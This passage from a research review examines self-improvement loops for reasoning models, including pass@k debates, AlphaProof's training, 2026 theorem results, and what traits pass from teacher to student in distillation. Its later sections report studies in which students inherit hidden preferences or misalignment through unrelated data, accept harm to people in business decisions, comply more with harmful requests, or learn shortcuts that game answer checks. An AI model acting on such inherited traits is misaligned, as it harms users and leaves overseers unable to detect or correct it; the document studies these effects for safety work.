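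Wen and colleagues used a model to check far more traces. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared a pretrained 32B Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The pretrained model caught up when they checked only the answers, but the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when they also checked the reasoning. AIME 2025 is the more useful test because it appeared after the pretrained model's training data ended. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC, which the pretrained model could solve within a few attempts, and no improvement on Minerva.

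They also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let sound reasoning reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of sound traces. In large groups, GRPO gives sound traces an average weight of

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and flawed traces an average of $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. With $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the weights are +0.61 and −0.61. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it succeeds more often, even though some flawed traces still earn a reward. This shows that sound reasoning becomes more common, not that the untrained model lacked it.

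The lead on AIME is better evidence of a new ability, but it depends on the judge, an 8B model distilled from R1. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each trace and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. It could still be biased toward a trained model's thorough style and against short solutions that leave steps out. This result and the hand checks by Yue and colleagues come from models of different sizes, so neither refutes the other.

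### Does one success in 1,000 attempts count?

Most people would not credit a student with an ability that appears once in 1,000 tries. Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Pass@1 gives equal weight to every success rate, but pass@256 puts 92 per cent of its weight on rates below 1 per cent, so it mostly measures whether a model can solve a problem at all. On five kinds of mathematics problem unlike those used in training, the 7B model before GRPO solved 14.9 per cent of problems at least a fifth of the time and 1.1 per cent at least four fifths of the time. After GRPO, the figures were 22.7 and 12.0 per cent, so the trained model can do much more if ability means solving problems this reliably.

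Rare successes are still valuable when a reliable verifier can find them. One valid proof is enough if a proof checker can confirm it, and a model can be trained on a solution that appears once in 1,000 samples if the developer draws enough samples. How rare a success can be and still be useful therefore depends on how many attempts the developer can run.

No finite test can show that a model's chance of solving a problem is zero. Kim and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent. In these studies, a "new" ability is usually one that became common enough to observe. Part of the dispute is therefore about how high the success rate must be to count as an ability, though a rise from one success in a million to one in a hundred would matter a great deal in practice.

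### Where could a loop get new abilities?

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Davis and Recht's analysis as a formal proof that the starting model limits this kind of training. This is true when each problem is considered in isolation, but practice on other problems can give the model a chance of solving one it previously had no chance of solving, as in the arithmetic experiments.

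Distillation from R1 shows that a student can gain abilities its teacher already has, but not how a model without a stronger teacher could gain new ones. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, but the models Yue and colleagues compared had at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether that training gave R1 abilities its much larger pretrained model lacked. Cai and colleagues' rounds come closer to a model improving on its own, but each round still begins with a teacher's solutions.

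Yue and colleagues suggest why gaining new abilities might be harder for language models than it was for AlphaGo Zero. A language model can't start from random attempts, so it relies on its pretraining to produce sensible ones, which keeps the search close to what it learned there. They suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to overcome this limit.

ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k its developers tested, so self-training does not always narrow a model. But if a model rates its answers only by its own probabilities, as in the theory of sharpening, further rounds keep training it toward the same answers. A loop without a stronger teacher needs another source of solutions, such as a larger search with a reliable verifier, or feedback from tools. To test this with Cai and colleagues' method, a developer could replace the teacher's 20 to 43 solutions in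 each round with rare successes from a much larger search by the model itself, then see whether pass@256 still rises.

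## Have such loops carried models past human performance?

At least one loop outside board games has taken a model far beyond the level it reached by imitation. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned mostly from proofs it had found itself, and in 2024 it solved an Olympiad problem that only five human contestants solved. Two years later, AI models proved theorems that no human had proved. But readers can't tell from a proof how the model that found it was trained, so these later results are stronger evidence of what models can do than of whether loops produced that ability.

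### What would count as evidence

In this section, a loop passes human performance if its model does better than the people whose work it first copied. The test problems have to be new, since a model can repeat a published solution that it could never have found. The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the repeated rounds. Developers usually enlarge the network, improve the pretraining data, allow more search and hire people to write new problems between generations of models, and any of these changes could explain a higher score.

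AlphaGo Zero came close to meeting these conditions, because its developers also trained the same network architecture on human games, and the self-taught version overtook the human-trained one. The equivalent test for reasoning would be to train two copies of a model on the same human data and then put only one through the loop.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof writes proofs for Lean, the proof checker that OptProver also used. A Lean proof consists of tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. For instance, in a proof that there are infinitely many primes, one tactic introduces $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$.

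In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. They then fine-tuned it on 300,000 single steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The network's ability at that point came from imitation alone.

The network reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs. At state $s$ it picks the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

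$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \gamma^{-V(s,a)-1},$$

where $N$ counts visits, $\pi$ is the network's probability for the tactic, $c$ controls exploration and $-V$ is the estimated number of steps left. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tactic that leaves 10 steps gets a $Q$ of 0.91 and one that leaves 100 gets 0.37, so the search prefers short proofs. The constant $\tau$ is 200, which makes the middle term almost the same for every tactic. A tactic with a probability of 1 per cent gets 98 per cent of the bonus of a certain one. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and its estimates of the remaining steps.

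Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. The search then works first on the part that looks hardest and scores the whole state by its longest branch.

To get enough practice problems, Hubert and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. A wrong translation is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, so it still provides practice. The main loop has four steps:

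1. A scheduler picks a statement and asks for a proof or a disproof, at random. It favours new statements and ones that recent attempts have solved only some of the time.
2. The search runs with a limit of 250 simulations at first. The limit rises by 17 per cent for each recent failure on that statement, up to 16,000.
3. Lean checks the result. Proofs and disproofs join the training data, and failed attempts don't.
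4. The network trains on a mixture of 90 per cent self-found steps and 10 per cent human ones, then guides the next searches.

This is expert iteration with a perfect verifier, except that it runs continuously instead of in separate rounds. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a statement the system has mastered gets a thousandth of the weight of one it solves only sometimes, which keeps easy problems from crowding out hard ones.

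A second loop improved the translator. The translator wrote Lean versions of problems that experts had already translated, and a low-compute AlphaProof tried to prove each version equivalent to the expert's. The versions it proved equivalent became training examples for the translator, much as in STaR, and the number of examples grew from about 7,000 to about 70,000. Hubert and colleagues then ran the improved translator on the original problems again, so the prover helped produce its own practice material.

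The main loop used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with about 10 for training the network to copy human steps. Success on unseen problems rose steadily from that first network's level. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more search. The network's size and the search method stayed the same throughout, so neither explains the gain. This is unusually good evidence that each teacher was better than the last.

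People wrote the million problems as well as the proofs that the model copied, but the loop had to find proofs for those problems. More computation certainly helped, though training the model to copy the same 300,000 steps for 80,000 TPU-days seems unlikely to have had a similar effect.

### Practising on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats the whole loop on a single problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Promising variants serve as examples for writing more, for up to 15 iterations, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the trained network then learns by trying to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. This training doesn't require any known solutions.

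The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two tests: 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Method and average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
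| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search, so the table doesn't directly show that training on variants beats searching for longer. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, each tenfold increase in computation added about 4.1 points on the Olympiad problems. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56 per cent with 500 TPU-days, not far below the 58.3 per cent reached with training. The same calculation for Putnam gives about 53 per cent, compared with 56.1. Returns to search usually diminish, so training's real advantage is probably larger than these estimates suggest.

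### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 Olympiad, so the problems were new to it. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98 per cent for the second, but only 7 per cent for the sixth.

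AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the sixth, the hardest of the competition, after two to three days of training on variants of each. Human contestants have nine hours for all six. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

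AlphaProof had therefore gone well beyond the proofs it learned from and outperformed most contestants on the problems it solved, but gold medallists still did better in far less time. The Olympiad score is weaker evidence about the loop than the training curves, because Gemini, AlphaGeometry 2 and human translators contributed to it.

### New theorems in 2026

Results from October and November 2026 show that models can go beyond what human authors had written. Perhaps the clearest case concerns 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some positive constant $c$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

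Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Many published theorems had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a model that only imitated the literature would have tended toward the wrong answer.

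OpenAI's models independently refuted the same hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm differs from exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The algorithm will never speed up a real computation, so its value is theoretical.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced this refutation along with results in two other fields. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. This result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

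The other field was quantum physics. OpenAI's model proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. An outside committee accepted the proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

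On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement of "full confidence" in the proof.

The amount of human help varied. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report by Konstantin Kakaes that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Because the Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with a model, the 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

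### Can distillation take the credit?

Anthropic's provenance statement for the 3-SAT algorithm gives the date, the human involvement and the amount of text the model wrote. That amount was 14 million tokens, or about ten million words by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so this was amplification on a large scale. The statement doesn't mention training. A model might make good use of so much computation because it learned from its predecessors' successes, because it had better pretraining, or because its developers ran more reinforcement learning without distillation between rounds.

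The other releases leave the same question open. Alpöge published Lean code without a readable paper, and OpenAI's announcement covers only the results and how researchers can verify and build on them. Most developers who publish their methods train on checked output from their own models, so the leading laboratories very likely do too, but that only makes the loop a plausible cause. To measure its contribution, a laboratory would need to give successive models the same search budget and compare their scores, as DeepMind did with versions of AlphaProof.

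### Do gains compound between generations?

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 partly on reasoning data from an internal model of the R1 type, according to its December 2024 technical report on V3. It then built the finished R1 from V3-Base and reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples for tasks such as writing and factual questions. Data therefore passed in both directions between the V3 and R1 lines, but only within one generation of models.

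Later models have inherited more from other models. The OpenThoughts model learned from QwQ-32B's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 learned from groups of specialist models. DeepSeek-V3-Base inherited some ability by accident, because its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Ability passed from one model to another each time, but gains compound only if the improved student then makes a better teacher.

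The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in January 2025 that this would happen. Willison (2025) quotes the central claim that "much of the point" of a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is to generate training data for the next one. When o1 eventually reaches a right answer, developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train its successor, o3, on what remains. Branwen argued that search improves results immediately, but the gains soon level off, and then only a better model can improve the search. A laboratory might therefore do best to keep its strongest model private, use it to train the next, and sell smaller distilled versions.

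Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the first models to reach human level will have less impact if the extra computation goes mainly to serving users. If it goes into training instead, the paper suggests that the cost might not hold progress back for long, because distillation can make the same ability cheaper in the next model.

Part of Branwen's argument has held up well. DeepSeek did use a reasoning model to train another model, and both 3-SAT results came from internal models, although companies may hold models back because of cost or safety. The advice to remove dead ends has mixed support. Li, Xi and colleagues got slightly better students by dropping the traces that changed direction most, but Xiang and colleagues argue that models need to see failed attempts to learn how to search.

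The prediction that gains would compound steadily has less support. DeepSeek's one well-documented round at full scale, from Dev2 to Dev3, raised its AIME score by about one problem in 30. Branwen also acknowledged that this kind of training might give only a one-time rise in benchmark scores, unless the gains carried over to very different tasks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecasts a much stronger effect. It describes a fictional company that repeatedly amplifies a model with longer thinking and many parallel copies, then trains a new model to get the same results faster. In the scenario, this begins to bring huge gains in early 2027 and helps produce a superhuman programmer. The scenario cites Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments on small algorithmic tasks as a sign that self-improvement had already had minor successes. AlphaProof would be a better precedent,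 since its gains lasted through a very long run on hard problems. The forecast date hasn't arrived. According to a note the authors added in November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo and colleagues, were more cautious, suggesting that passing human intelligence may take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. This fits the evidence on copying a fixed teacher, since someone still has to produce a teacher worth copying. AlphaProof supports the need for scale. It is harder to reconcile with the need for stronger base models, because a network of only 3 billion parameters did the proving, although the much larger Gemini supplied its problems and variants. A strong base model probably matters more outside formal mathematics,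 because a small model can't rely on Lean there to reject its mistakes.

### Where no reliable verifier exists

Even in mathematics, AlphaProof did best where translation into Lean was reliable. The table compares the translator's accuracy on 50 representative Olympiad problems, measured before the 2024 competition, with the share of past Olympiad problems AlphaProof solved using 500 TPU-days per problem.

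| Subject | Correctly translated (per cent) | Solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| Number theory | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Combinatorics | 33.3 | 20.3 |

Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with less useful practice in combinatorics. The subject may also be hard to express in Lean, for people as well as models. Experts failed to formalise one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on their first day of trying.

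A wrong translation does little harm in training but can be serious in a published result. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, including whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which the proof checker can't check.

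Most other work has no equivalent of Lean. A historian can't look up what would have happened if a war had ended differently, and two good editors may disagree about an essay. Another model can act as the judge, but its mistakes become part of the next model's training. Song and colleagues also found almost no benefit when models checked their own answers to trivia questions. The *AI 2027* scenario depends heavily on the assumption that models will become good enough at judging subjective work for the loop to spread beyond mathematics and code.

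In some fields, reliable checks are slow. If a laboratory experiment takes three months, a loop that waits for the results can complete only four rounds a year, while a prover can check a proof almost immediately. A simulator would be faster than the experiment, but the model might learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Ability learned with a verifier may also carry over to tasks without one. Hu and colleagues' student model trained only on mathematics but also improved on graduate-level science questions. Those questions still have definite answers, so this is limited evidence that the ability would carry over to essays or business plans. Research mathematics poses a further difficulty, according to Hubert and colleagues, because progress there also depends on inventing new concepts. Lean can confirm a theorem about a new concept, but it can't score whether the concept is interesting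 or useful.

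## What else passes from teacher to student?

Developers distil a model to pass on only its ability, but the student often changes in other ways too. Some students have complied with harmful requests more often after training on harmless reasoning traces, and others have picked up a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers. Most of these experiments cover a single transfer from teacher to student, so they are weak evidence about what happens over many rounds.

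### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, measured confidence by asking a model whether its own answer was correct and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no". They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

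$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\rvert,$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers and has accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. Suppose a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 but gets only 60 per cent of them right. It gives the other half with a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of those right. Its calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

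Yeom and colleagues argue that STaR makes models overconfident because it trains them only on their correct solutions. Their method, EPICAR, also trains the model to solve problems from its correct solutions, but adds a second task in which the model reads both correct and wrong attempts and learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each is correct. The table compares the two methods after three rounds on MATH problems. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then calibration error.

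| Model | Before | STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.3, 0.841 | 3.5, 0.838 | 3.3, 0.871 |
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6, 0.376 | 7.4, 0.382 | 8.6, 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3, 0.496 | 13.5, 0.494 | 14.4, 0.415 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.4, 0.101 | 38.2, 0.124 | 42.3, 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7, 0.093 | 43.2, 0.273 | 43.5, 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9, 0.196 | 49.5, 0.179 | 49.8, 0.131 |

STaR can damage calibration, but it doesn't do so consistently. Only Qwen3 4B clearly fits the argument. STaR raised its accuracy by 2.5 points and nearly tripled its calibration error. The 8B Qwen model improved on both measures, and the Llama models barely changed. Even the 4B model's confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.68 to 0.77. On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the model's calibration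 error fell from 0.364 to 0.099.

EPICAR gave a lower calibration error than STaR for four of the six models and a higher one for the two smallest. It was better than STaR at separating right answers from wrong ones in all six. When a vote gave more weight to confident answers, the 8B models trained with EPICAR did as well on MATH-500 with 10 samples as the STaR versions did with 30.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

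Like STaR, EPICAR grades attempts by their final answers, so it can also accept faulty reasoning like the substitution trick in the algebra example. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number and correctly gets 1/4. On 13/39, crossing out the 3s gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the first attempt and discards the second, so the trick appears in the training data only where it gives the right answer.

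The damage depends on how often a shortcut succeeds. Crossing out digits gives the right answer for only four two-digit fractions, apart from trivial cases such as 10/20, so proper cancelling would produce far more of the accepted solutions. This difference matters over several rounds because, as Chang and colleagues showed, STaR tends to strengthen whichever steps the model is already more likely to take.

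A check on the final answer can also reject good reasoning. If a model solves a problem but omits the expected formatting, the checking program may mark the solution wrong, and EPICAR would then train the model to treat it as unreliable. Yeom and colleagues found that performance collapsed unless they forced each answer into the right format.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A stricter check on reasoning would not stop everything a teacher passes on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it. *Nature* published the work in 2026. The basic experiment has four steps:

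1. The researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. A copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, trains on these lists.
4. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt.

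The first student often names owls as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and when the trait was misalignment rather than a preference for an animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to people and chess moves. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. A simple classifier could hardly tell number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from the control lists. But the effect varied widely. Three animals became less popular with the Qwen students after training, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

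How the student is trained also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that this result depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with all its weights trained named cats 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest LoRA addition did so 87 per cent of the time. With 500,000 lists, the student with all its weights trained also acquired a strong preference for cats.

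Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still stands. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when given the same prompt, but in 0.9 per cent when given Qwen's usual prompt. Developers can therefore miss a trait if they test the student under conditions that differ from those in training.

Cloud and colleagues held that number lists carry a trait only between models with the same base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The owl prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the network's internal activity. Adding that vector to the student makes the teacher's numbers slightly easier to predict, so training moves the student towards it, and the student acquires the love of owls. Adding the vector to a model with a different base helps less with predicting the numbers. A shared base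 is not strictly necessary, though, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between small models that differed in their initial weights, training data and size.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, as they usually do in an amplify-then-distill loop. Abilities can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a copy of the student practised counting letters, then wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made the student better at counting letters.

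A trait can also pass between model families when students train on ordinary solutions. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a 32B Qwen model to serve as teachers, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They trained students on each teacher's solutions to science and mathematics questions, using only questions that both teachers answered correctly. They then tested the students on management decisions in which the profitable option put people at risk. A 7B Qwen student avoided the harm 58.7 per cent of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher and 31.0 per cent after learning from the other. For Granite, an 8B model from another family, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 per cent. The teachers differed by 31 percentage points, so both students picked up most of the difference.

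Much of this came from about 2 per cent of the tokens, at places where the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, while leaving out random tokens did not reduce it. A pair of teachers made from a Mistral model had weaker and less consistent effects, and the Qwen teachers' attitudes did not carry over consistently to refusing harmful requests.

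### Refusals after training on reasoning traces

Safety can also decline when nobody has given the teacher a bad trait. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students DeepSeek distilled from R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from. However, the three safest models in that study all reason at length.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless traces about mathematics, code and general reasoning, then gave them 300 harmful requests. The share of requests fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent for the 3B model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent for the 7B model. The 14B model, a Gemma model and a Ministral model did not show the same pattern, so this is a risk to test for, not a general rule. The two affected models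 also gained little from the training. For example, the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.4 to 10.8 per cent.

The affected models could still recognise harmful requests. A simple classifier could detect these requests from the models' internal activity with 98 per cent accuracy, but it could no longer predict whether a model would refuse them. Zhu and colleagues identified a direction in that activity that separates refusing from complying, and penalised movement along it during training. The penalty restored safety in both models and preserved their reasoning scores.

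### What on-policy distillation spreads

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that a teacher's other traits can pass to the student even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B teachers to give harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The teachers gave harmful but coherent answers to 83.3 per cent of test questions, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. The table gives the students' rates.

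| Training method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its answers | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

In a test with a 14B Qwen model, removing harmful answers from the students' own text before each update did not help, because the teacher's scores were enough to pass on the trait. Training on mathematics problems passed on much less of it, which is encouraging for loops that train mainly on mathematics, but the students still showed the trait about four times as often as the original model.

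*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) examines which abilities spread beyond the training task. When teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics problems also brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming. Weaknesses also spread. One teacher was better than its student at mathematics but worse at science, and training on mathematics alone lowered the student's science score. A teacher from a different base model mostly affected the student's performance on the kind of task used in training.

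This complicates merging specialists. When Li, Kong and colleagues combined two teachers, the student's scores moved towards those of whichever teacher was assigned more prompts, even in subjects assigned to the other. They measured abilities, not safety, but they warn developers not to treat how prompts are divided between teachers as a safety boundary.

A student can also acquire a fault that its teacher doesn't show. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher's scores favoured overlong, repetitive answers, and the student learned to write them instead of learning to reason like the teacher. *ErrOPD* (2026) found that on-policy distillation may only delay the transfer of a rare teacher error, so a test early in training could miss it.

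Good behaviour also passes from teacher to student through distillation. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the teacher's pretraining had focused on safety. The student learned more of that safety through on-policy distillation than by training on the teacher's text, and kept most of its own usefulness.

### Shorter traces

Developers usually judge a method for shortening reasoning traces by accuracy and tokens saved. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, checked other behaviour. L1, a method that shortens traces with reinforcement learning, lowered Qwen3 8B's rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8 to 58.8 per cent, while its score on multilingual questions rose from 65.9 to 68.2. L1 hardly affected a smaller model's safety, but that model less often responded that a question had no answer in the text it was given. Zeng and colleagues' own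 method, which took safety into account, raised one distilled model's rate of safe responses from 71.5 to 82.2 per cent, so shortening does not have to reduce safety.

Whether people can still check the reasoning depends on what the training removes. A trace without repeated checks and abandoned approaches may be easier to follow. But if the missing text contained steps of the argument, the network has to do those steps internally. Truncated-reasoning self-distillation encourages this because the student learns to answer after reading only part of the trace. If a model with no trace returned "1/4" for 16/64, a reader could not tell whether it had cancelled properly or crossed out the 6s. Someone would have to think of testing it on a fraction like 13/39, where crossing out the 3s gives the wrong answer.

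Full traces also have limits. R1-Zero's traces were long but hard to read. Even a careful reader of Tang and Yen's correct solutions would probably not have guessed which teacher wrote them.

### Several rounds

Christiano's proposal requires every round to preserve alignment. Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds, but they measured the model's confidence, not its alignment. The other experiments on calibration, hidden traits and safety described here test a single transfer from teacher to student, and only the distillation half of the loop. They show that a round can fail to preserve alignment, but not whether the damage grows over repeated rounds.

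The trait could fade over repeated transfers. In Askin and colleagues' on-policy test with general prompts, the student acquired 79 per cent of the teacher's excess in harmful answers over the original model. If each new student started from the original model and copied the same share from the one before, the rate of harmful answers would fall to about 30 per cent after five transfers. With mathematics problems, it would fall to about 11 per cent after two. STaR restarts from the original model each round, but a loop that keeps training the same weights would not dilute the trait.

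Selection could also counteract this fading. If a trait helps answers pass the check, as a shortcut that often works would, answers with that trait make up more of the next round's training data. The trait can then grow even if each student copies it imperfectly.

Developers can try to repair a model between rounds. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to their original behaviour, even without prompts about safety. Tang and Yen had less success with preference training, which made their students more cautious, but students of different teachers still differed. Developers have to notice the problem before they can use either method, and using an aligned teacher also requires an earlier model that they still trust.
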